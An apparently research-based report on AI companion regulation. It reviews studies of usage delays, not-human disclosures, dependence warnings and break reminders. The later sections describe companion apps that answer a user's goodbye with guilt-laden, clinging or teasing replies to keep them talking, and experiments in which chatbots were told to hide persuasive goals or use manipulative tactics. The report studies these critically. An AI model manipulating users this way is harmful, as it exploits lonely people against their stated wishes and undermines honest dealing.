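The best-known evidence that a short delay helps comes from one sec, an app that adds a wait before a chosen app opens and lets the user cancel. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) recounts a six-week field experiment with 280 people in which one sec reduced actual openings by 57%. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, who published the experiment in 2023, attributed the fall to people giving up on about a third of their attempts when the wait appeared and making fewer attempts as the six weeks went on.

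The version of one sec in the field experiment combined a wait, an option to give up and a message asking people to reflect, so the 57% can't be attributed to the wait alone. A separate online experiment with 500 people tested each part individually. The option to give up had the largest effect, and the message had no detectable effect. In Norway, the length of the wait mattered much more than the log-out button. One reason may be that someone who opens an app out of habit needs only an easy way to change her mind, while someone an hour into a game first needs time to disengage.

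The one sec participants had picked the apps they wanted to use less and accepted the delay in advance, which makes it closer to a precommitment than to the breaks that gambling companies imposed. People who never wanted to cut down might respond as TikTok's teenagers did. The delay appeared before use began, when many people were probably reaching for the phone out of boredom or habit, so the study provides little evidence about how a delay would affect someone already absorbed in a conversation. Because Riedel developed the app, an independent replication would be valuable.

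The effect of one sec lasted six weeks, but the effects of prompts often fade sooner. Ahmed and colleagues describe a study in which smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but their effect weakened over two weeks. They also cite a review that found strong lockouts more effective than notifications, although users often found them frustrating.

Fewer minutes or app openings may not be the right goal. Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people, mostly students, through 1,445 social media sessions and asked how much they regretted each one. Regret depended much more on whether people had stayed longer than they intended than on the length of the session. It was also higher at night. With a reminder based only on session length, a planned two-hour conversation would count as worse than the twenty minutes that the woman in Buffalo hadn't meant to spend at 1 a.m.

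Delays also fit some products better than others. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways of making a chatbot slower or harder to use, with 24 people doing short writing tasks. They considered long waits before each reply but left them out because they expected the waits to feel punitive. A single pause after an hour would be less intrusive than a wait at every turn, but it could still come at a bad moment. A gambler locked out for 15 minutes misses some bets, whereas the woman in Buffalo might be halfway through describing the worst part of her divorce.

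## Telling users that an AI is not human and cannot return feelings

Norway's 15-minute breaks kept gamblers away for longer, although the gamblers learned nothing from them. New York's notice interrupts users of AI companions for only a second or two, so to protect them it probably has to change what they believe or are thinking about. Defenders of reminder laws often argue that people become attached to a companion because they forget that it is an AI. Researchers can test that idea by changing how they describe a chatbot while keeping its replies the same.

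### Identity and intent in a political chat

The best test of a plain identity disclosure was about politics. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a particular position (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. One group saw no label. A second saw a card marking the chatbot as AI before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same card and banner, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its assigned position and the order to hide its purpose.

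| What participants saw | Average move towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label on its own made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also didn't noticeably change how warm or manipulative people found the chatbot. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% remembered it afterwards, though this figure is slightly inflated because 29.5% of those who saw no label also said they remembered one. The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% said they had been.

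Quoting the instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence, and the estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 issues. People who had read the instructions argued against the chatbot more and rated it about five points colder out of 100, but they were not significantly angrier. The explicit instructions made this large difference even though the researchers had presented the chatbot to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so participants could already guess whose side it was on. The card contained several facts, and the experiment can't show which mattered. For example, the order to hide the goal may have put people off more than the goal itself.

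Nobody in this experiment was attached to the chatbot, and the conversations lasted only two to six turns. People have little reason to defend a political chatbot they have just started using. The woman in Buffalo has told her companion about her divorce, and if she read that the company had instructed it to be affectionate, she might decide that hers was different. Still, the result suggests that learning about its instructions could affect her, because she probably doesn't know what they are, whereas she already knows that she is talking to a machine.

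A company can also be dishonest in an intent disclosure, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure, and a user of an AI companion might see it hundreds of times.

### Where the AI label made a difference

Some experiments have found that people respond less warmly when they think a reply comes from an AI. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) studied 492 students using a procedure that helps strangers become close quickly. Participants answer personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory is, and read a partner's answer to each. The researchers prepared all the partner's answers in advance, using either real students or a language model playing fictional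 students.

The part of the study that tested labels included 334 of the students. The researchers told some that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers. Closeness afterwards averaged 4.17 on a nine-point scale among students who believed their partner was human and 3.72 among those who believed it was an AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students also wrote less when they believed their partner was an AI (182 words against 198).

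Closeness still grew under the AI label, by 1.03 points over the conversation, compared with 1.21 under the human label. This happened within about 15 minutes, with an older model whose answers could not respond to anything the student wrote. The researchers also excluded anyone with mental health difficulties, so the study provides little evidence about the users lawmakers worry about most.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, which the researchers attributed either to a human or to an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a human had sent them. Their ratings fell when they suspected, without any prompting, that the human had used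 AI to help write the reply. A review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, reports that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate a text lower if they believe an AI wrote it. It adds that people still prefer human empathy, even though they sometimes rate an AI's more highly.

These studies are not evidence that reminders work, because they compare people who believe their partner is human with people who believe it is an AI. A companion user who gets a reminder nearly always believes already that the companion is an AI. The 0.45-point difference in closeness is the effect of removing the belief that the partner is human, which the woman in Buffalo doesn't hold. She is more like the students who knew from the start that their partner was an AI and grew closer to it anyway.

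For a user who already knows she is talking to an AI, the relevant comparison is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, between people who believed the source was an AI and people who believed this and also saw a label. They found no difference, though they were measuring persuasion rather than closeness. The experiments on closeness and empathy are better evidence for Washington's requirement that providers prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, because people feel somewhat closer to a companion they take for a person.

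### Knowing that it is a machine and feeling cared for

People who are attached to an AI often say they believe one thing about it and feel another. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people aged 18 to 35 who had formed an emotional bond with an AI, 35 of whom called it a romantic partnership. Twenty-one spoke of the AI as having a consciousness of its own. In many of these discussions, they also acknowledged that it was a program driven by data. Chen and colleagues use the term "emotional realism" for intimacy that seems authentic because the user's own feelings are real, whatever the machine is.

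On this account, people can become attached to an AI without being mistaken about what it is. People who cry at a film know that the actors are unharmed, and a caption saying so would stop few of them from crying. The woman in Buffalo feels real relief when a warm reply arrives, and she can feel it while knowing that the reply came from an AI.

Other users describe something closer to deliberate pretence. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation. One said that you "fake yourself into believing that they really do have empathy" because it is more comforting. A reminder gives such a person information they already have but have chosen to set aside.

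*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found the same split in 3,930 Reddit posts by people whom a language model guessed were teenagers. Knowing that a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. Because the researchers had searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress and overuse, the posts show that these feelings can persist despite that knowledge, but not how often they do.

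Frei and Sparzynski point to the ELIZA effect, first observed in 1966, in which people attribute emotions to a computer program even when they know what it is. A program's behaviour seems to matter more than its label. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reports an experiment in which giving a chatbot a human identity raised one measure of users' empathy towards it from 3.15 to 3.39, while making it express more emotion raised the same measure from 2.96 to 3.58. If companion chatbots work the same way, a disclosure at the top of the screen would have to counteract the effect of hours of affectionate messages.

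Correcting users might still help if a companion's influence comes from being seen as humanlike. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or social health. Among the Replika users, however, those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to report that it had affected their relationships with family and friends more (a correlation of 0.52), generally for the better.

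These results don't show that making Replika seem less human would have reduced the effects, because the researchers randomised who used Replika, not how human it seemed. Enjoying the chats may have led people both to see Replika as more human and to credit it with more influence. Participants were also paid to use it, and four weeks after the study, only 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had continued using it, compared with 62% for the word games.

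On the first day of Guingrich and Graziano's study, participants rated how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". Those who wanted it more later saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), but general loneliness did not predict this. Guingrich and Graziano also cite a 2008 experiment by Epley and colleagues, in which people who were told they would probably end up alone attributed more mind to machines.

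This is some of the limited evidence that step 2 of the argument, that hot states change how people weigh information, applies to the need for company. It suggests that the woman in Buffalo could accept at breakfast that her companion is a program but find that harder to keep in mind at midnight. The evidence is only suggestive because the first-day ratings predicted how people saw Replika up to three weeks later, so they may reflect a lasting trait as well as a passing mood.

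### Would "it cannot feel" tell users more?

Telling users that an AI cannot return their feelings at least addresses the question of the woman in Buffalo, who asked whether her companion would miss her. People also seem to distinguish humans from machines by whether they can share feelings. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, labelling a reply as human helped mainly when the reply emphasised sharing the person's emotions and caring about them.

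But if people already discount such replies when they come from an AI, they must mostly assume that an AI doesn't feel, so "it cannot feel" isn't new to them either. In the experiment in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), participants' belief that AI can have feelings averaged 2.31 out of 7 before they met the chatbot. Attached users may well differ, since 21 of the 52 people in Chen's interviews spoke of the AI as conscious. If so, the disclosure would be new mainly to the users with the strongest reasons to reject it.

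Banks and Li came closest to testing this disclosure directly. They recruited passers-by at places such as community fairs and a museum, gave each person one of two descriptions of a Replika companion called Jackie to read, and then had them chat with it for 15 minutes. One description attributed Jackie's warmth to "deep mind and emotion", while the other described a simulation "without any mind or emotion behind it". People who read the first were somewhat less sceptical that Jackie could be a companion in the sense of being present and in tune with them. The description made no such difference to whether they thought Jackie could inspire or fulfil them.

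Like the experiments with human and AI labels, this one had no group without a description, so we can't tell whether the claim of emotion made Jackie more appealing or the denial made it less so. The claim probably had the larger effect, because most people were sceptical to begin with. Participants were also judging a potential companion they didn't know, which is very different from giving up an existing one. The result supports stopping companies from advertising a companion's feelings more than it supports telling users that it has none.

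The claim that an AI cannot return feelings may also be untrue. Banks and Li note that prominent AI scientists publicly disagree about whether current or future systems could have anything like consciousness. A flat statement that a companion cannot feel therefore claims more than anyone has established. The wording in New York's unsuccessful bill, "unable to feel human emotion", is easier to defend because a machine might have some kind of experience without having a human one, though most readers will probably miss that distinction. North Carolina's proposed statement that companions do not experience emotions like love leaves less room for doubt.

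A more cautious disclosure, such as "there is no good evidence that this companion has feelings", would be more accurate, but a person who badly wants to be loved could read it as grounds for hope.

Companies could avoid the problem by disclosing things they know, such as whether they instructed a companion to express affection and whether another customer with the same settings would get the same affection. "We designed this app to say that it misses you" can be true whether or not the machine feels anything. It is a more useful answer to the question asked in Buffalo than "You are not communicating with a human". It is also an intent disclosure, the kind that worked in the political experiment, though no one seems to have tested such a sentence on people attached to a companion.

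### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in February 2026 that reminding users that a chatbot is not human could make matters worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) describes two ways this might happen.

The first is through confiding. People tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a person because they don't expect it to judge them, tease them, or repeat what they said to everyone at school or work. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder that the companion isn't human might encourage a user to confide more and become more attached as a result.

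The reminder could also cause distress. Some people who get comfort from a companion are also sad that it isn't human, which researchers have called the "bittersweet paradox" of emotional connection with AI. For someone who feels that she has nobody else, the reminder could deepen the isolation that led her to the app. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme cases, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a user who hopes to join the companion in its own reality.

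The steps in this argument have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Users already know that it is a machine | Nearly everyone in the political experiment, and most attached users in interviews | Strong for adults |
| Knowing this does not prevent attachment | Closeness grew under the AI label; users describe the same thing | Fairly strong |
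| People confide more because it is not human | Users' stated reasons, but no sign of it in the closeness experiment | Mixed |
| Confiding increases attachment | Research on human relationships, and some on AI | Moderate |
| Reminders increase confiding | None | Untested |
| Reminders cause distress | Users' accounts of sadness about what the companion is | Plausible but untested |
| Reminders contribute to suicidal thoughts | One young person's final message | Speculative |

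Kleinert and colleagues found that students disclosed slightly less in total when their partner was labelled an AI, because they wrote less. Words about oneself, emotions and other people made up about 34% of their text under either label. How much a student disclosed was not clearly related to how close she felt, although *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that emotional conversations with an AI deepened attachment. The students answered questions about treasured memories, which are fairly safe to share. The advantage of a listener who can't gossip should be larger for a secret that could get someone fired.

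The first argument is also hard to reconcile with its premise that reminders fail because users already know they are talking to an AI. If they already know, it is unclear why a reminder would make them more confident about confiding. It could do so by bringing a known fact to mind at the right moment, but it might equally bring to mind a reason to hold back. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

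The argument about distress doesn't have this problem, because a fact can hurt someone who already knows it. Most people would think it harmful to remind a widow every three hours that her husband is dead.

The suggestion about suicide has much less evidence behind it. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join a chatbot in its reality, but neither she nor Laestadius links that message to a reminder. A harm this rare and serious would be unlikely to show up in an ordinary trial, so operators would have to look for it in reports of individual cases.

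Neither researcher wants to abandon reminders. In Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), Campos-Castillo called for research on how to word and time them. (She also said New York's law requires the statement about human emotion, but the enacted notice does not contain it.) Both researchers expect reminders to do less harm during less emotional conversations. If the midnight notice does hurt lonely people, following the European Commission's advice to repeat it when users may be in distress would mean showing it at the worst time.

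### The case for reminding users anyway

Some users don't know what they are talking to, which is one reason researchers in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) suggested reminders within the chat. The 98% figure comes from adults in online studies and can't be applied to a nine-year-old or someone with dementia. Even if it held for everyone, an app with a million users would have about 20,000 who were mistaken or unsure. For them, an identity disclosure is new information, so the experiments that compared "human" with "AI" are relevant to them.

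Young children may need a different disclosure, because a child could accept that her companion isn't human and still think it is alive, as she might with a pet or a cartoon character. New York's coming law for minors seems to address this, since it also forbids outputs suggesting that a companion is alive. A notice would achieve little if the companion's next message contradicted it.

Contradiction is also a danger for adults who are losing touch with reality. Dohnány and colleagues, writing in *Nature Mental Health*, propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other, strengthening the user's harmful beliefs, making the relationship seem deeper and isolating her further. A notice from the operator helps by coming from outside that exchange, but "You are not communicating with a human" doesn't contradict the belief that a conscious being is trapped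 in the software. The user may also ask the companion what the notice means and trust its answer more than the notice. Several people who met Jackie asked it whether it had a mind or was alive.

There is a case for reminding well-informed adults too. Banks and Li describe research in which people attributed mental capacities to machines by default, particularly when they had a lot to think about. Other studies have found that people can treat a machine as if it had a mind, even if they would say it has none when asked. A survey may therefore overstate how firmly the woman in Buffalo believes, in the middle of a conversation, that the machine has no mind. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, made much the same point when he defended the reminder.

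If he is right, the notice can work even if it tells users nothing new, just as a question that repeated drinkers' own doubts about reaching a goal made them less committed to it. The strongest evidence against him is the political experiment, where a banner stayed on the screen throughout and changed nothing. But people discussing government policy for a few minutes are much less tempted to forget that they are talking to a program than someone who has just asked a companion whether it would miss her.

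### The missing trial

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial comparing companion users who received repeated reminders with those who did not. Supporters and critics of reminders are both extrapolating, mostly from single conversations between strangers and from interviews with people who may never have seen a reminder.

The state laws take effect at different times, which offers a partial substitute. An operator with customers in many states could compare how long people talk before and after a notice appears, using states without the notice as a control. Its records would show whether people logged off, but not why they left or whether they felt worse.

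A randomised trial with four groups could answer more. One group would see New York's sentence, another would see "We designed this app to say that it misses you", a third would see a blank notice that took just as long to dismiss, and the fourth would see nothing. Researchers would ask participants beforehand how lonely they felt, and the next day about their mood and their attachment to the companion. The blank notice matters most for Bores's argument. If it got people to stop as often as New York's sentence did, the protection would come from the interruption, and operators could drop the words that might hurt lonely users.

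## Warning users about emotional dependence on an AI

The woman in Buffalo knows that her companion is a program, but she probably doesn't know what talking to it every night for a month might do to her. A warning about dependence could tell her something new, provided it is true. Researchers have mostly measured whether people become attached to an AI and want more of it. They have much less evidence on whether users find it hard to cut back or whether other parts of their lives suffer.

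### What a month of conversation does

The strongest evidence comes from two randomised trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that included humour, simulated emotion, stories about itself and signs of interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person either personal and emotional topics or political ones.

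People who talked to the warmer versions were 6.0 points sadder on a 100-point scale when their conversations ended than people who talked to the colder ones. They were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Talking about emotions instead of politics increased that inclination by 7.5 points, and increased reliance, such as wanting to take problems to the AI between sessions, by 8.6 points. In the second trial, with 1,506 other people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on interest in companionship a month later.

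In the first session, participants found the warmer versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Sadness at parting grew over the month, though mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that something was ending.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they consider a sign that dependency is forming. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the relationship-seeking AI was combined with emotional topics, there was one more for every 11. The pattern is a trend in participants' ratings, not a clinical diagnosis.

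The warmer versions improved mood slightly after each conversation but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help but did no direct harm. That comparison is weaker because assignment to the two trials was not random.

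### Time spent and topics discussed

In another trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

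People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. This result is the most likely to appear in a warning, but it is only a correlation. The researchers did not decide who would be a heavy user, and someone having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how participants would have fared without one.

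The random assignments produced small differences, some of them unexpected. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent, but slightly lonelier, than those free to choose their topics. Holding time constant may distort these comparisons, because the assignment also affected how long people talked (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text).

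The two trials' results on personal conversations seem to conflict. These conversations increased reliance in one trial and were associated with lower dependence in the other. However, the trials used different measures, and one compared personal conversations with political ones while the other compared them with conversations on any topic participants liked. A warning that confiding in an AI makes people dependent would go beyond this evidence.

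Conversations may also affect whom people turn to next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After talking for five minutes, 70.1% of those assigned to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human.

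Most of the gap seems to come from a fall in preference for AI among people who talked to a human, rather than a rise among those who talked to the AI. Judging by the sizes of the groups, about 68% of those who talked to the AI had already chosen it beforehand, so their preference hardly moved. Among those who talked to a human, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. They had found the stranger less judgmental than they expected, by about one standard deviation. That may be more useful for the woman in Buffalo to know than anything about the risks of her app.

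Shi and colleagues also analysed data from the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Over the month, participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when conversations turned personal. Personal topics were associated with slightly lower dependence scores in the trial, so people may come to prefer an AI as a confidant without feeling that they need it.

### How many users are affected

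OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that these users numbered 1.2 million, since more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its system has to tolerate some false alarms. It also said the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

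The figure was much higher in a study of dedicated companion apps. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%. The behaviours did not necessarily lead to harm.

The two percentages differ so much mainly because they measure different things. OpenAI looked for people whose attachment might come at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and its denominator was everyone who used ChatGPT that week for any purpose. Nguyen's team studied people who had chosen a companion app, and counted a whole conversation if a single message contained a relevant behaviour. Only 9.8% of users' messages did.

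An average over all users also hides that emotional use is uneven. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

### A sample warning

A warning based on these results could read:

> In four-week studies, people who talked to a warm, friendly AI were sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in AI companionship afterwards, than people who talked to a colder one. They enjoyed the warm AI less as time went on, and their wellbeing was no better. Some users report becoming dependent on an AI in ways that disrupt their studies or social lives, but we can't tell you how likely that is for you.

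| Phrase | Evidence | Does it show cause and effect? |
|---|---|---|
| "sadder when conversations ended" | 6.0 points in the trial by Kirk and colleagues | Yes |
| "more interested in AI companionship" | 5.8 points in the same trial | Yes |
| "enjoyed the warm AI less as time went on" | Ratings fell over 20 sessions, while those of the colder AI rose | Yes, compared with the colder AI |
| "their wellbeing was no better" | No detectable difference after a month | It makes a large benefit over four weeks unlikely |
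| "Some users report becoming dependent" | Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected | No, only that people say it happens |

The warning shouldn't say "Using this app more will make you lonelier", because that presents a correlation between heavy use and loneliness as cause and effect. It also shouldn't say "AI companions are addictive", since the trials recorded mild sadness and stated intentions, and most participants coped well. The claim in New York's pending bill that a companion "can foster dependency" is defensible if "can" means only that this sometimes happens.

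The figure of one in 11 comes from a comparison with people who talked to a colder AI about politics, not with people who used no AI. The outcome was a pattern in ratings that was fairly common even in the comparison group, at about 18% when calculated from the reported odds. A company or lawmaker would therefore be wrong to restate the figure as "one user in 11 becomes dependent".

OpenAI's 0.15% can't be used as a personal probability either, because it measures the share of users showing signs in one week, not how many new users will develop them over a year. The woman in Buffalo, who is lonely and uses an app sold for companionship, also differs from the average ChatGPT user. To estimate her risk, researchers would have to follow new users of companion apps long enough to see who can't cut back and whose life suffers, and compare the whole group with similar people who never started.

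The sample is also rather long. Smokers found labels less credible when researchers added a sentence to them, and a user halfway through a conversation won't read four sentences. The full text could appear at sign-up, with a shorter version later, such as "People often miss a warm AI more over time, even as they enjoy it less."

### Before the conversation or during it

Kirk's results give a reason to warn people in their first days with an AI companion, before repeated conversations make them attached. However, one experiment suggests that information may have more effect when people receive it while they are being influenced.

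In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use a manipulative tactic in ten of its 28 turns. It might flatter the user, favour a brand, claim human memories, slip in an unrelated topic or encourage something harmful. Some participants read a briefing on these tactics beforehand. Others had a cartoon dog beside the chat. When a separate AI suspected a tactic, the dog barked, named it and asked them to think again.

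| Help that participants received | Share of steered choices in which they followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Warning in the moment, which they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning in the moment, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Half of the participants without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning.

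These results count against a simple preference for informing people in advance, but they don't show that doing so is useless. The briefings were followed by a drop of about 12 points, which could easily be real, since each group had only 30 people and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073). The dismissable warning also didn't do significantly better than the briefings. A larger experiment might find that both work.

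The warning may have protected people, but it didn't seem to make them more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the dismissable warning did not detectably increase flagging. People who saw it also didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards.

One possible reason is that the detector made participants more hesitant in general. It raised about four alarms per person at turns where the researchers had planned no manipulation, so participants saw a warning at almost every second reply. People might tolerate that for half an hour of trip planning, but someone using a companion AI would probably switch the detector off.

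The tasks were also unemotional. A person loses nothing by turning down a hotel, whereas the woman in Buffalo would have to turn down comfort from something she is fond of. The experiment therefore can't show whether a hot state would weaken such a warning, but it does support putting a warning next to the choice it concerns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues contrast this with a shopping study in which explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the influence of a chatbot that promoted products. They also describe SHIELD, a system that detects manipulative messages from companions, but its developers had tested it only on artificial one-turn conversations, not with users.

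### When the companion answers a goodbye

An AI companion's own messages may counteract a warning more than anything else does. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded manipulatively in 37.4% of cases on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Replika did so in 31% and Character.AI in 26.5%. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

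The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion implied that it would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something interesting to come or described physically holding the user back.

The researchers then tried five of these replies on 1,161 people who had just chatted with an AI called Jessie for 15 minutes. Everyone said goodbye and was free to leave. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When Jessie wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. When Jessie wrote "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they stayed for 42 seconds.

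Curiosity explained much of the effect of the teasing message. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as people objected to what Jessie had said. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed longer. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

Guilt may matter more in an established relationship than it did in this study, where participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described AI companions that often voiced needs, including one that constantly asked his user to reassure him that she loved him. They said such pleas were effective and made them feel obliged to care for the companion. These are self-reports, but they come from people much more like the woman in Buffalo.

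Suppose a user tells her AI companion at 1 a.m. that she is going to bed, and it replies that it has one more thing to tell her. The reply is personal, immediate, and about the choice she is making, while the notice she saw at midnight was about something else. Better wording in the notice would do little to overcome the reply's advantages.

A warning would be more likely to work if it appeared when the user says goodbye. It might say, "This app may try to keep you talking. You can close it now." In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary of a talk on the research, De Freitas (2026) reported that curiosity was less likely to keep people talking if they thought they were being manipulated. That fits the finding that people resisted a political chatbot once they had read its instructions. But people are least likely to resent the teasing message. Participants in another experiment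 recognised it as somewhat manipulative, yet it made them no keener to abandon the app than a neutral farewell did. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to stop using it.

Such a warning would also miss most conversations. In three sets of real chats, only between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a goodbye, though the share rose above half in some of the longest. And a companion can hold a user's attention well before she tries to leave. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. (The romance may not have caused this, since people who are absorbed in a conversation may be likelier both to flirt and to stay.)

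The simplest remedy is for the company to stop sending the manipulative replies. Flourish shows that this is possible. If the company displays a warning beside them instead, the user still has to resist manipulation by the same company that is warning her.

OpenAI has tried to put the caution into the conversation itself by training ChatGPT to encourage real-world relationships when a user seems emotionally reliant on it. In one of its examples, a user prefers talking to AIs and ChatGPT replies, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." Users may listen to this more readily than to a banner, but they may also find it so considerate that they like the chatbot even more. OpenAI has reported nothing about how users respond. It estimates that replies falling short of its standards on emotional reliance became about 80% rarer, but that doesn't measure whether users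 became less dependent.

### Break reminders

Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would notify users when they had spent an hour on the platform, and in 2025 OpenAI added "gentle reminders" to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. Neither company appears to have published evidence on whether people who see these reminders stop, come back later or feel better. Hourly messages to Danish gamblers had no detectable effect, so there is little reason to expect much from a reminder that users can dismiss at once.

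Session length may also be a poor trigger for warnings. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used ChatGPT more tended to be more dependent on it, but even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so an hourly reminder would rarely have appeared. Nguyen and colleagues suggest responding to patterns that recur and build on one another across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance together with growing deference to the AI's judgment. Open-source models could satisfactorily detect 12 of the study's 14 behaviours in at least one set-up.

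Detection would still produce many false alarms in a general-purpose product. If 0.15% of a million ChatGPT users, or 1,500, were heavily attached, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would send a warning to 1,350 attached users and nearly 10,000 others. On a companion app, where attachment is more common, a smaller share of the warnings would be mistaken. In ChatGPT, the warning would have to make sense to people who are not dependent, so it could suggest a break or offer information but couldn't tell users that they have a problem.

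## Precommitment: choosing limits in advance

If the woman in Buffalo sets her companion app at breakfast to lock at 11 p.m., stopping her at midnight doesn't depend on a warning. Robert Strotz was the first economist to analyse such choices formally. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), he considered people who expect to abandon their plans even if nothing unexpected happens. They can choose only plans they will follow, or they can use what he called precommitment and fix their future behaviour now, "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty" for misbehaving. Strotz himself chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this cost him interest on the money.

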